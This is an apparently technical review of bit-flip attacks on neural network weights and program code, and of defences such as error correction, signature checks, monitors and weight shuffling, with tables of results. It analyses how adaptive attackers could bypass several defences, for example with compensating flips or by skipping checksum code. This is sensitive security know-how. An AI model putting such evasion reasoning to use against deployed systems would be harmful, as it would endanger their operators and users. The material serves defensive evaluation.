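| 260 | 769 | 137 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 1,170 | 19.1 | 23.9 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 312,778 | 23.0 | 48.7 |

An attack with 26 flips raised the perplexity of the undefended Qwen2-0.5B to 11,935. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the public layout needs about 600 errors to do the same damage to the protected model, an effort ratio of 23. They did not run an attack with 600 errors, but their measurements put the number needed between 260 and 650, a ratio between 10 and 25.

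Once the key has leaked, the shuffle gives no dependable advantage over a public layout, so the results are less reassuring than the paper's summary of them. Rahaman and colleagues point to the runs with 650 errors on Qwen2-0.5B, where an attacker with the key did much less damage than one facing the public layout. With 1,300 errors on that model, the attacker with the key did over three times as much damage as the one facing the public layout. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker with the key did more damage at every error count in the table.

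### When an attack "fails by construction"

Rahaman and colleagues write that the adaptive attacker "fails by construction". This is a theorem for attacks that only flip signs. These attacks cause at most one error per weight, so the decoder can always correct a codeword that covers no more than t weights, even if the attacker has the key.

Whether the theorem applies depends on the configuration. With 12 weights per codeword and t = 12, its condition is only just met. If SANAI protects three bits per weight instead of four, a codeword covers 16 weights, and sign flips alone can cause more errors than the code can correct. The light code for image classifiers, with 24 weights per codeword and t = 4, falls far short of the condition.

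Because the condition held in the test, the adaptive attacker could not succeed. It optimised the right objective, but it could only flip signs inside a protected layer, and the decoder was certain to undo those flips. The code-aware attacker broke the same configuration just by making a second flip in the same weight.

The choice of protected layers matters just as much. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a ten-flip attack on one layer cut the MMLU score to 27.0%. The score stayed there when SANAI protected 10% or 20% of the weights, because the selection did not include that layer. At 30% it did, and correction restored the score to 71.0%. The adaptive tests used 40% coverage, and all the flips fell inside the protected layers. An attacker who knows which layers are protected can search the other 60% of the weights. A defender cannot protect everything, because the check bits need room in the unprotected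 layers. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that this room runs out at about 48% coverage, after which check bits have to go into the protected layers.

They also neither attacked nor protected the embedding and output matrices, which turn words into numbers and numbers back into words. These matrices are plausible targets. Liu and Chen cite TrojBits, which attacks word embeddings, and another attack that corrupts the scale factors of quantised weights. Each scale factor affects a whole group of weights.

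SANAI guarantees that sign flips in the protected layers do no lasting harm as long as the check bits are intact and no codeword covers more than t weights. Few defences against bit flips offer such a firm guarantee. However, an adaptive attacker would choose other bits and might still succeed.

### What detectors watch

A detector gives the attacker a different problem, which is to do damage without changing whatever the defence monitors.

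RADAR is one of the schemes that check a short signature of each group of weights. Liu and Chen tested a version with a two-bit signature for every 512 weights. Their attacker took a single flip that ruins the undefended model and added a second flip in the same group to keep the signature unchanged. On all three models tested, the two flips did about as much damage as the single flip did without a defence, so RADAR only doubled the number of flips needed. The attacker knew RADAR's full configuration, so the result is weak evidence of how well RADAR works against an attacker who does not know the keys it stores for each layer.

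HASHTAG also compares signatures of the stored and running model. According to Wang and colleagues, the hash function that computes them rarely gives two different inputs the same result, which should make compensating flips much harder to find. An attacker can instead flip bits outside the layers that HASHTAG checks.

NeuroPots monitors decoy neurons for changes. Rahaman and colleagues call these honeypot neurons in their paper on BARE-AI. Nothing steers attacks that use no gradients, such as the sign-bit attack and CoarseHammer, towards the decoys. An attacker who follows gradients but knows how the defender places the decoys could exclude them from the search.

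BitShield watches the model's behaviour instead of its weights. For every input, it computes how the last layer would have to change to turn the model's answer into a uniform guess, and measures the total size of that change. Before deployment, the defender records the smallest, average and largest values over the training data. The system then raises an alarm if a value falls outside

[min − 0.3 × (average − min), max + 0.3 × (max − average)].

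The defence is based on the reasoning that any bit flip that changes the answer also disturbs the process that leads to it. An adaptive attacker would therefore look for flips that change the answer while keeping the value the defence checks inside the permitted range.

### Flipping the program instead of the weights

Chen and colleagues designed BitShield for models compiled into standalone programs, where an attacker can flip bits in the program code as well as the weights. They flipped every code bit in 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of these flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and about 80% of the harmful flips made the model assign most inputs to one class. A defence that checks only the weights misses attacks on the code. Quantisation makes weights harder to attack, but it did little to protect the code.

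The code that compares signatures is part of the program. Chen and colleagues show that one bit flip can make the program skip the comparison, so an attacker can bypass even a perfect checksum of the weights without matching it.

BitShield therefore ties its monitor to the program code. When the defender compiles the model, the compiler uses a checksum of the code to scramble numbers that the monitor needs. While the program runs, it recomputes the checksum and uses it to unscramble the numbers. If an attacker has changed the code, the numbers come out wrong and the monitor's result is likely to fall outside the normal range. Separate checks before each layer stop the program if the checksum differs from the original.

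Chen and colleagues report that BitShield stopped 97.51% of attacks on average and added 2.47% to running time. They tested three attackers who knew the model and the defence; two flipped bits in the code and one flipped bits in the weights. The average can mislead because an attacker with a copy of the program can try flips on it in private and use only those that raise no alarm. Unless the tested attackers already did this, the 2.49% of attacks that got through are a better guide to the risk than the percentage stopped.

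The checksum is another obvious target. BitShield uses Adler-32, which is fast but meant for accidental errors. A thorough test should therefore include several flips chosen so that together they leave the checksum unchanged, the method that defeated RADAR.

### Raising an alarm and restoring the model

Chen and colleagues use "detection" and "mitigation" interchangeably, so their 97.51% is the share of attacks that BitShield detected, not the share after which the model recovered. Someone has to load a clean copy of the model to restore correct answers.

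BARE-AI, by contrast, reports detection and repair separately, and the gap between them is large for language models. The SANAI results show a similar gap. When the code-aware attacker overloaded codewords in Qwen2-0.5B, the decoder detected the attack every time but could not restore the weights. An operator who responds to the alarm can therefore limit the damage even when correction fails.

Using check bits to correct errors also reduces the number of errors they can reliably detect. In the code that Rahaman and colleagues chose for a hardware version of SANAI, any two valid codewords differ in at least five bits. A decoder can correct up to two errors, since the damaged codeword is still closest to the original. A checker that only raises an alarm can detect up to four, since four flips cannot turn one valid codeword into another. With more than two errors, the correcting decoder may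 choose the wrong codeword. In their tests, it silently wrote incorrect weights in 44% to 47% of such blocks. They therefore built the hardware to raise an alarm and left the repair to software.

A repair rule can do more harm than the attack. When RADAR finds a mismatch, it suppresses the affected group of weights, because it has no record of their original values. In Liu and Chen's test with random errors, the undefended Qwen2.5-0.5B failed in 0.2% of trials, and the version with RADAR failed in all of them. This is an extreme case, because each trial flipped about 860,000 bits, far more than any Rowhammer attack on a neural network has managed. But an attacker who knows the repair rule could still try to trigger it on the groups whose loss would damage the model most.

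## The case for shuffling, premise by premise

Aegis, SANAI and BitShield leave each weight in its usual place in memory. Other defences, including HammerDodger and DeepShuffle, move the weights, on the reasoning that an attacker who cannot find the critical bits can only flip bits at random. HammerDodger and DeepShuffle do this by reordering the network's channels, which does not change its answers.

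### Why the order of the channels does not matter

Take a small network with two inputs, a layer of three channels and one output. For the input (2, 1), it computes:

| Channel | Weights on the two inputs | Value | Weight in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3, −1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 2·4 − 1·5 + 3·1 = 6. Swapping channels A and C in memory changes the first layer's stored weights from 1, 2, 3, −1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 3, −1, 1, 2, and its three values become 1, 5, 4. If we reorder the next layer's weights in the same way, from 2, −1, 3 to 3, −1, 2, the output is 3·1 − 1·5 + 2·4, which is still 6. But a flip aimed at the first stored weight now hits channel C instead of channel A.

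The same holds for any order. Let P be the permutation matrix that reorders the channels, W₁ and b₁ the weights and biases of one layer, W₂ the weights of the next, and f the activation function between them. Because f acts on each value separately, reordering before f or after it gives the same result, and PᵀP is the identity matrix. Therefore

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁).

The same argument applies to convolutional layers, where each channel is a whole feature map. The defender also has to move each channel's four batch-normalisation numbers. Where a network adds the outputs of two layers, as ResNets do, both layers need the same channel order. Luo and colleagues count 14 orders that a defender can choose separately in ResNet-18. None of this requires retraining or reduces accuracy.

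### Four designs for stored weights

HammerDodger, by Gongye and colleagues, shuffles the channels about once a second. It also shuffles them while loading the model from disk, so the original order never appears in memory. A monitor runs 20 reference images through the network in turn and compares the raw output scores with those of the clean model. When the average difference passes a threshold, the monitor reloads the model. With a low enough threshold, all three test networks kept nearly all their accuracy under replayed attacks that had previously reduced it to chance. This result depends on the monitor as well as the shuffling, because the flips still do great damage under some channel orders.

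ObfusBFA shifts the weights instead of permuting them. Yan and colleagues insert dummy neurons, whose weights are all zero, and dummy layers, which pass their input on unchanged. Each insertion moves the weights after it to new addresses. The table shows how replayed flips from progressive bit search affected five networks.

| Network | Flips | Accuracy before | Undefended, after | With ObfusBFA, after |
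|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 30 | 85.36% | 11.46% | 82.53% |
| ResNet-32 | 14 | 84.38% | 11.81% | 82.00% |
| ResNet-34 | 30 | 85.70% | 19.84% | 83.63% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 75.84% | 0.10% | 75.85% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 84.26% | 18.14% | 84.39% |

Targeted attacks also mostly failed. The success rate of T-BFA fell from over 99% to between 0.11% and 21.4%, and that of a one-flip backdoor attack fell from 100% to zero. BitHydra, an attack that makes language models more expensive to run, failed on all three models tested. These results are less impressive than they look, because the design of ObfusBFA rules out most of a replayed attack's hits in advance. Before inserting anything, ObfusBFA lists the addresses of the most sensitive weights, which are much the same addresses that a replayed attack targets. It then discards any arrangement that would leave a sensitive weight at one of them.

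DNN-Defender works inside the memory chip, swapping rows that hold sensitive weights with randomly chosen rows. Zhou and colleagues choose which rows to protect by running progressive bit search many times, each time skipping the bits that earlier runs found. They report 91.71% accuracy for ResNet-20 under attack, the same as for the undamaged network. The attacker attempted 1,150 flips and the defence was protecting 1,150 bits, so apparently no flip succeeded. The experiment shows that the swaps can block flips aimed at protected bits, but it does not test what happens when flips hit unprotected bits.

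RREC changes the order of the bits inside each weight. According to Gongye and colleagues, it also requires the defender to quantise and retrain the model, which the other designs do not require. Yan and colleagues quote the RREC paper as reporting a 5.8% increase in running time and practically unchanged accuracy.

### DeepShuffle and "2.3 times the effort"

Luo and colleagues built DeepShuffle for shared FPGAs, chips whose circuits several cloud customers can configure at the same time. It defends against Deep-Dup, a black-box attack that corrupts weights on their way from memory to the chip. For every inference (each input the network processes), DeepShuffle draws new channel orders and sends the weights in those orders.

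DeepShuffle's software only reorders the pointers it uses to read the weights, so the weights stay where they are in main memory. As built, it would therefore not protect them from Rowhammer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same idea could work against other attacks, but a version for stored weights would have to move the data.

Shuffling disrupts the Deep-Dup search by making its measurements unreliable, because a position where an attack did severe damage in one inference carries different weights in the next.

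In the main black-box tests, the attacker tried to ruin overall accuracy within 1,000 rounds, using five candidate positions per round (ten for the speech network M5):

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Undefended: rounds | Accuracy after | DeepShuffle: rounds | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 241 | 11.98% | 1,000 | 72.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 68 | 11.8% | 456 | 11.8% |
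| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 213 | 0.22% | 1,000 | 6.84% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.78% | 374 | 0.52% | 1,000 | 60.7% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.13% | 2 | 0.13% | 20 | 1.88% |
| M5, speech commands | 84.0% | 49 | 3.0% | 351 | 3.0% |

VGG-11 and ResNet-50 kept most of their accuracy. ResNet-20 and M5 fell to about chance, with effort ratios of 6.7 and 7.2. Luo and colleagues count ResNet-18 as successfully defended because its accuracy did not fall as far as the undefended model's, but at 6.84% accuracy it is useless for almost any purpose. They acknowledge that compact networks are harder to protect.

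A targeted attack on pictures of ships cut an undefended VGG-11's accuracy on ships from 93.2% to 1.8% in 434 rounds. With DeepShuffle, accuracy was 95.0% after 1,000 rounds. The defence worked less well on ResNet-20, where accuracy on ships fell from 93.0% to 69.75%.

According to the paper's abstract, DeepShuffle improves VGG-11's accuracy by about 93% "even after increasing the attacker's effort by 2.3×". The 93% is the difference between 95.0% and 1.8% on ships, in percentage points. The 2.3 comes from giving the attacker 1,000 rounds, when the attack on the undefended model had needed 434. The attack still failed, so 2.3 is only a lower bound on how much DeepShuffle increases the effort needed for this goal. The introduction applies the same factor to the untargeted attack on VGG-11, where the correct figure is 1,000/241, or 4.1.

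### An attacker who knows about the shuffling

Luo and colleagues then removed the limit on rounds and assumed an attacker who knows the principle of DeepShuffle. This attacker responds by trying more candidate positions in each round. The search generates new candidates in four ways and measures each on 128 images, so

queries = candidates × 4 × rounds × 128.

The results for ResNet-20 were:

| Candidates | Rounds, undefended | Rounds, DeepShuffle | Queries, undefended | Queries, DeepShuffle |
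|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 456 | 174,080 | 1,167,360 |
| 20 | 16 | 193 | 163,840 | 1,976,320 |
| 100 | 11 | 112 | 563,200 | 5,734,400 |
| 500 | 7 | 106 | 1,792,000 | 27,136,000 |

All these attacks brought the defended network below 12% accuracy, so DeepShuffle delayed the attacker but did not stop the attack. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 500 cut the rounds from 456 to 106 but multiplied the queries by 23. The attack that used the fewest queries on the defended network needed 7.1 times as many as its counterpart on the undefended network. When the attacks with the fewest rounds are compared instead, the defended network took 15 times as many rounds.

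Luo and colleagues write that an adaptive attacker can counter the randomness only by using more candidates, which seems too strong. An attacker could also measure each candidate under several orders and keep the one that does the most damage on average, which is the natural objective when the secret order keeps changing. The paper doesn't test this attack, which might need fewer or more queries than the attacks in the table.

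Shuffling less often made the defence much weaker. With 20 candidates, the attacker needed 193 rounds when the order changed for every inference, 93 when it changed for every second inference and 73 when it changed for every fifth.

### The argument these designs share

The case for moving weights around has four premises:

1. Damaging bits are rare.
2. The attacker cannot tell where they now lie.
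3. Flips that miss them do little.
4. The defence moves everything that matters.

If all four premises are true, shuffling turns an attacker's chosen bit flips into random ones, which the network can tolerate. Gongye and colleagues make a similar argument from an experiment on a ResNet-20 with 92.6% accuracy. Ten chosen flips reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas a larger number of random flips barely affected it. The designs differ in how much they rely on each premise, and some premises have much better evidence than others.

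### How rare are damaging bits?

Rakin and colleagues found a contrast in 2019 between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones, which is good evidence that damaging bits make up a small share of a model's weights. Their number could still be large, because Yan and colleagues put critical bits at less than 0.01% of the total, which allows for up to about 9,350 in ResNet-18.

Zhou and colleagues' test of an attacker who knows about DNN-Defender gives a sense of how many there are in practice. This attacker tries all the protected bits without success and then keeps searching among the others. On VGG-11, protecting 8,000 bits instead of 2,000 made the attacker use about six times as many additional flips for the same damage, so plenty of damaging bits lay outside the first 2,000. Only with 24,000 protected bits did the attack come down to the level of random flips. (Zhou and colleagues describe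 24,000 bits as about 4% of the model. That would give VGG-11 only 75,000 weights, fewer than the much smaller ResNet-20 has, so the true share must be far lower.)

Shuffling channels does not spread flips over the whole model, which weakens the argument that critical bits are safe because they make up only 0.01% of the total. That share would be reassuring if each flip were equally likely to land anywhere in the weights, since thirty flips would then have about a 0.3% chance of hitting even one critical bit.

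Damaging bits are not rare, however, in the code of the program that runs the model. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each compiled model's code, and the later BitShield experiments also found that such bits are not rare.

### What a shuffle hides

Papers on shuffling often measure its strength by the number of possible orders. Gongye and colleagues note that a layer with n channels has n! of them, and Luo and colleagues point to the 512! orders of a layer in ResNet-18. Even 16 channels, the number in the early layers of ResNet-20, have

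16! = 20,922,789,888,000

orders, or about 2 × 10¹³. An attacker has no hope of guessing the right one.

The attacker does not need to guess it, however. Suppose that one channel is critical and the attacker aims a flip at one fixed place. The flip hits the critical channel whenever that channel happens to be in that place. If it is, the other 15 channels can stand in any of 15! orders, so the chance of a hit is

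15!/16! = 1/16.

Nearly all of the 2 × 10¹³ orders differ only in how they arrange channels the attacker isn't targeting. Likewise, a larger layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ orders, but a given channel can be in only 64 places.

The odds get longer when the attacker needs more precision. If the defence also shuffles the layer's 16 input channels, a flip hits one exact weight with probability 1/256. If an attack needs three particular channels of one layer to be in three particular places, the chance is 1/(16 × 15 × 14), or 1 in 3,360. But an attacker can target the same position in all 16 channels and be certain of hitting the critical one. That takes 16 times as many flips, which may well be too many for a real attacker, but it is a very different obstacle from having to make 2 × 10¹³ guesses. SANAI's keyed permutation instead hides which weights share a codeword, so these odds do not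 apply to it.

Another way to see what shuffling achieves is to consider the average damage. Let dᵢ be the damage a flip does when channel i occupies the place that the attacker hits. Over all orders, the expected damage is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n.

Shuffling reduces the expected damage from a flip from that of the most sensitive channel to the average across channels. This is a big improvement if a few channels are far more sensitive than the rest. But if a flip in one of 16 channels ruins the network and flips in the others do nothing, the attack will still ruin it one time in 16.

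A permutation matrix is orthogonal, like the rotation that Liu and Chen apply to language models. Their rotation spreads a channel's unusually large values over many positions, but a permutation moves the channel without changing its values.

Shuffling within a layer also leaves the layer's overall sensitivity unchanged. Luo and colleagues attacked the 19 convolutional layers of ResNet-20 one at a time. Without a defence, a search confined to layer 7 or layer 19 needed only about 30 rounds to reach chance accuracy, less than half as many as a search over the whole network. With DeepShuffle, attacks on layers 10 to 18 left accuracy at 60% or more after 400 rounds, but the smaller layers, such as the first four and the last, were less well protected. An attacker who knows the architecture can therefore still choose a sensitive layer, even if not a sensitive weight within it. Deep-Dup's black-box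 attacker cannot target a layer so precisely, but a white-box attacker who flips stored bits could.

The shuffling itself may also reveal the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) concerns attackers who want to steal a model's weights by measuring side channels, the physical traces a computation leaves, such as its power consumption. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which swaps each item in a list with a randomly chosen one. Its division step leaked enough information for earlier researchers to recover the weights, and the paper presents a version that resists this attack with little overhead. Yan and colleagues tried a side-channel attack on ObfusBFA and recovered only 0.7% of the bit locations, which is encouraging, though the result covers one attack on one design.

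HammerDodger and DNN-Defender depend less on secrecy than the shared argument suggests. Both assume the attacker can find the moved weights, so they rely on moving them again before the attacker can flip their bits.

### Whether a miss is harmless

After a shuffle, a flip that misses its target weight is still partly targeted. Channel shuffling moves whole 8-bit weights, so a flip aimed at a top bit always lands on another top bit. This changes the new weight by 128 steps, whereas flipping a randomly chosen bit changes a weight by about 32 steps on average. The flip also stays in the same layer, which the attacker probably chose because it was sensitive. ObfusBFA's insertions also preserve the bit position when each weight fills a byte. RREC changes the bit position, but an 8-bit weight has only eight rotations.

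The familiar experiment with random flips therefore underestimates the damage a misdirected attack can do, though the difference may not be large, because most top bits are harmless on their own. A better test is to shuffle the model, apply the attacker's flips and measure the damage, as Gongye and colleagues did. On their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, the monitor often reloaded the model after only one to three flips. Some of those reloads may have followed mild damage, since the threshold was adjustable, but the misdirected flips were clearly not all harmless.

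ObfusBFA's larger tests show how small losses accumulate. Yan and colleagues replayed between 113 and 156 flips on three networks:

| Network | Flips | Accuracy before | With ObfusBFA, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 113 | 85.36% | 80.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 156 | 75.84% | 69.45% |
| VGG-16 | 149 | 84.26% | 80.11% |

Losses of four to six points are far smaller than those of the undefended models, whose accuracy fell to between 0.10% and 10.54%. But they are still large enough for users to notice.

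A bit flip is harmless in some of ObfusBFA's dummy parts but not in others. A flip in a dummy neuron does nothing, because a zero weight before or after the neuron always cancels its value. A dummy layer is an identity matrix, which multiplies each channel by 1 and adds nothing from the others. If its weights are stored in 8 bits and the largest is 1, flipping the top bit of a zero subtracts one whole channel from another. The defence therefore adds some sensitive bits, though an attacker who does not know where the layer is could hit them only by luck.

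Random flips occasionally ruined undefended language models in Liu and Chen's tests, but each trial flipped far more bits than a real attack could, so the result is weak evidence against a defence that faces a few dozen flips. High-precision tensors are a more practical exception. Abumandour and colleagues found that almost any handful of flips in them can ruin the model.

### What stays in place

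Neither HammerDodger nor DeepShuffle changes the order of the first layer's inputs or the last layer's outputs. According to Luo and colleagues, shuffling the first layer's inputs would require rearranging every incoming image, and a colour image's three channels allow only six orders. Shuffling the last layer's outputs would require tracking which output stands for which class. They consider both unnecessary because the other side of each layer can still be shuffled into an enormous number of orders.

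Leaving the last layer's outputs in place helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. All the weights that contribute to "goose" stay in the same block of memory, although their order within the block changes. TBT and TA-LBF attack only this layer and choose specific weights, so shuffling within the block should still disrupt them. But an attack that accepted any suitable weight in the block would be more likely to succeed.

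The last layer's biases are even more exposed. There is one for each class, in the order of the outputs, so HammerDodger's shuffle does not move them. Flipping a high bit in one of these 32-bit integers could give one class the highest score for every input, reducing accuracy to chance. Gongye and colleagues took their flips from progressive bit search, which usually considers only weights, so their experiments do not cover this possibility. Their monitor would very likely detect such a flip because it compares output scores directly.

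ObfusBFA has different gaps. In language models, Yan and colleagues insert nothing into the attention modules, which relate words to one another, because insertions there would interfere with stored intermediate results that speed up the model. The attention weights therefore move only if an insertion comes before them in the same stretch of memory. ObfusBFA does move program code, by inserting instructions that do nothing. Under replayed attacks on the code, every model in the main tests kept its original accuracy. Channel shuffling does not protect against these attacks because it does not move any of the vulnerable code bits that Chen and colleagues counted.

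DNN-Defender moves rows in order of priority, so its coverage depends on how many rows it can move. A row that the search did not flag gets only limited protection, and a search that covers only weights would not flag a row of biases.

### The defenders' replies

Designers of these defences do not generally claim that shuffling is enough on its own. Gongye and colleagues added their monitor because shuffling can still place a critical weight at the location the attacker targets. If a flip has a 1 in 16 chance of ruining the model, a system that detects the damage and reloads within a fraction of a second keeps the failure short. Reloading took 26 milliseconds for ResNet-20 and 210 for ResNet-18. Under attack, it reduced the ImageNet network's throughput by less than 10%, although the smaller networks lost more.

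They can also point to the low cost, which makes even partial protection attractive:

| Defence | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| HammerDodger | 0.8% to 1.4% less throughput, without reloads |
| DeepShuffle | 2.4% to 2.8% more time per inference |
| RREC | 5.8% more time |
| ObfusBFA | 6.6% more time |
| DNN-Defender | 0.02% more chip area |

Apart from RREC, these designs work on a finished model without its training data. A company that has downloaded a model and can't retrain it has few other options.

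When reviewers objected that DeepShuffle becomes less effective as the attacker tries harder, Luo and colleagues agreed, but replied that a moving target is meant to make attacks slower and less likely to succeed, and that extra rounds make the attacker easier to detect. This is a reasonable defence of a sevenfold increase in effort. At least on ResNet-20, it is harder to reconcile with their claim that DeepShuffle brings the attack close to random, because when Rakin and colleagues tested constant reshuffling on that network, the search still did far more damage than random faults.

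Yan and colleagues answer attacks on biases by limiting their defence's scope to exclude attacks that flip arbitrary bits without modelling what the hardware allows. This excludes some unrealistic simulations, but not CoarseHammer, which Abumandour and colleagues ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

The remaining reply is to reshuffle frequently, though the designs differ widely in how often they do it. DeepShuffle changes the order for every inference and HammerDodger every second, while Yan and colleagues suggest a new ObfusBFA arrangement about every ten minutes. A new order makes old knowledge of the layout useless, but the odds for a flip aimed without any knowledge stay at 1 in 16, and reshuffling cannot undo a flip that has already happened.

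## How long a hidden layout stays hidden

A secret layout protects a model only until an attacker learns it, so defenders change it periodically. How often they need to change it depends on how fast an attacker can work.

### The timing condition

Suppose the layout changes every T seconds. An attacker needs L seconds to learn the current layout and F seconds to flip one chosen bit. The layout protects that bit if the two steps together don't fit between two changes:

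L + F > T.

An attack that needs k flips takes longer, but this helps the defender only if each layout change also repairs the model. Then the attacker has to start again after every change, and the condition becomes L + kF > T. Otherwise earlier flips stay in place and the attacker can add one per interval, so the first condition applies however many flips the attack needs.

| Defence | Layout changes | Time to learn the layout | Time to cause the flips |
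|---|---|---|---|
| HammerDodger | Every second | Assumed to be zero | "Dozens of seconds" |
| ObfusBFA | About every ten minutes | No estimate | "Multiple hours" in one passage, "dozens of seconds" in another |

HammerDodger meets the condition on its own figures. If a flip takes 30 seconds, even an attacker who learns each new layout instantly is 29 seconds too slow. The weak point is F, which Gongye and colleagues took from *DeepHammer*. An attacker who could do part of the preparation before a shuffle would need less time after it. Gongye and colleagues shuffle while the model loads to guard against such an attacker, but they don't measure how much preparation could carry over between later shuffles. A cautious defender could shuffle more often. One shuffle takes 2.4 milliseconds for ResNet-20 and 14.4 for ResNet-18, so ten a second would use about 2% of the running time for ResNet-20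 and 14% for ResNet-18.

The case for ObfusBFA's ten-minute update interval is weaker. Yan and colleagues justify it by saying that an attack takes hours, but elsewhere they say an attack takes dozens of seconds and compare that with the update time of less than a second. However quickly each update runs, the attacker has ten minutes between updates. At 30 seconds per flip, an attacker who knew the layout could make 20 flips in that time, more than the 13 that ruined ResNet-18 in 2019.

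One estimate may be for a whole attack and the other for a single flip. ObfusBFA's updates launch a newly generated version of the application, which should remove earlier flips if it starts from a clean copy. The condition with k flips may therefore be the right one. Even then, ten minutes is enough time for many published attacks unless learning the layout is slow. Shorter intervals look practical. Yan and colleagues needed about 0.8 seconds to rebuild the mathematics library, so rebuilding it every 20 seconds would use about 4% of a processor's time.

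### Blind attempts add up

An attacker can also skip the learning step and flip bits blindly. In the earlier example, a flip aimed at a fixed place had a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the critical channel. If the layout changes between attempts, the attempts are independent, and the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is

1 − (15/16)^n.

This gives 0.51 for eleven attempts and 0.94 for 44. At 30 seconds each, eleven attempts take five and a half minutes.

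Reshuffling less than doubles the work of a blind attacker. If the layout never changed, the attacker could try the 16 places in turn and would need 8.5 attempts on average. With a new layout for each attempt, the average is 16. Reshuffling mainly helps against attackers who can learn the layout.

A blind attacker needs many more attempts to hit a more precise target. If each attempt has a small chance p of success, the attacker reaches even odds of succeeding after about 0.69/p attempts. When the defence shuffles both sides of a layer with 16 channels on each side, for example, the chance is 1 in 256, so even odds take 178 attempts, or an hour and a half at the same pace. Each miss also leaves a flipped bit somewhere in the model, which may reveal the attack.

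### Reshuffling does not repair damage

The small network in the previous section gave an output of 6 for the input (2, 1). Suppose an attacker flips the top bit of channel A's first weight, which changes it from 1 to −127. Channel A's value falls from 4 to −252 and the output becomes

2·(−252) − 1·5 + 3·1 = −506.

Shuffling the channels still gives −506, because the corrupted weight moves with its channel. Shuffling preserves all of the network's outputs, including incorrect ones.

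Persistent damage also makes attacks that need several hits much easier. The chance that three particular channels out of 16 occupy three particular places at once is 1 in 3,360. But an attacker who keeps every earlier hit can collect the three one at a time. With one blind flip per layout, the average number of flips needed is

16/3 + 16/2 + 16/1 ≈ 29.

This assumes that later misses don't undo earlier hits and that nobody reloads the model in the meantime.

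The damage lasts until the defender loads a clean copy of the weights. HammerDodger's monitor runs one of its 20 reference images after each batch of 128 inputs and averages the latest 20 results. At the speeds Gongye and colleagues report, running all 20 images takes about 1.1 seconds for ResNet-20 and 30 seconds for ResNet-18, although severe damage can push the average past the threshold sooner.

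On ResNet-20, a blind attacker with a 1 in 16 chance of success every 30 seconds would ruin the model about once every eight minutes. If the monitor reloaded it within about a second, the model would give bad answers roughly 0.2% of the time. With shuffling alone, the model would give bad answers from the first successful attack until somebody restarted the system.

The monitor does not respond to damage below its threshold, and reshuffling preserves that damage indefinitely. Reloading the weights on a fixed schedule would remove it and produce a new layout each time. At the reported loading times, one reload a minute would take 0.04% of the running time for ResNet-20 and 0.35% for ResNet-18.

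### What a shuffle gives away

The time an attacker needs to learn a layout is harder to estimate. Much of the evidence comes from research on stealing a model by measuring the power a device uses while running it. Defenders in that field shuffle the order of the calculations, while HammerDodger and ObfusBFA change where the weights are stored in memory. Both approaches rely on a random arrangement staying secret.

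In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) studied a small ARM processor of the kind used in household and medical devices. Without shuffling, 100 power traces (each a recording of the power used during one run) were enough to recover every weight of a small network. Shuffling the calculations in software offered "no security improvement", because the time and power used by the division step in the Fisher–Yates shuffle depended on the numbers involved. A classifier trained on such divisions recovered the shuffle's random choices from a single trace with 100% accuracy, which allowed the attacker to put the calculations back in order.

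This attacker could measure the chip's power supply directly, which an ordinary cloud customer can't do. The chip also had no circuit for division, which made the leak worse. The result shows that a shuffle can leak quickly, but not that an attacker could read HammerDodger's layout on a server.

Ganesan and colleagues moved the shuffling into dedicated hardware. In tests of the repaired software from *Make Shuffling Great Again*, a few hundred traces revealed the weights of an unprotected network, while 50,000 were not enough to recover a weight from the protected one. The traces still revealed the weight's sign and the number of neurons in each layer. An attack such as CoarseHammer, which needs the architecture but not the weights, could use the neuron counts.

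HammerDodger's interval already allows for a fast leak of the layout, so such a leak alone would not defeat it, but it would be much more serious for ObfusBFA. If a flip takes 30 seconds, a ten-minute interval prevents precise flips only if the attacker needs at least nine and a half minutes to learn the layout.

Yan and colleagues treat side-channel attacks as out of scope but argue that they are impractical, partly because the attacker has no timing profile of the original model. However, their threat model gives the attacker that model's architecture and weights, as well as the software that runs it, so an attacker with similar hardware could measure a profile. Their one side-channel experiment, which recovered few bit locations, is better evidence that these attacks are impractical.

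### Why n places do not mean n! measurements

Papers on side channels, like those on bit flips, often measure a shuffle's strength by the number of possible orders. Ganesan and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 64! traces to steal the 64 shuffled weights of one neuron, which would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces a second.

A more realistic rule considers only where the targeted calculation can occur. Suppose the attacker examines one fixed moment in every trace. If the shuffle spreads the calculation evenly over n moments, it occurs at the chosen one in only 1 run out of n, and the correlation between a correct guess and the measurements falls to about 1/n of its former value. The number of measurements needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, so

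measurements with shuffling ≈ n² × measurements without it.

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) takes this rule from earlier work by Mangard and colleagues. Its hardware starts each layer at a random neuron and then continues in the usual order. Under the rule, an attacker needs 1,024², or about a million, times as many measurements for a layer of 1,024 neurons. This rotation allows only 1,024 orders, but by the same rule a full shuffle, with 1,024! orders, would require no more measurements, because each calculation would still have 1,024 possible moments. Dubey and colleagues still consider a full shuffle more secure, but they chose the rotation because it needs almost no extra hardware.

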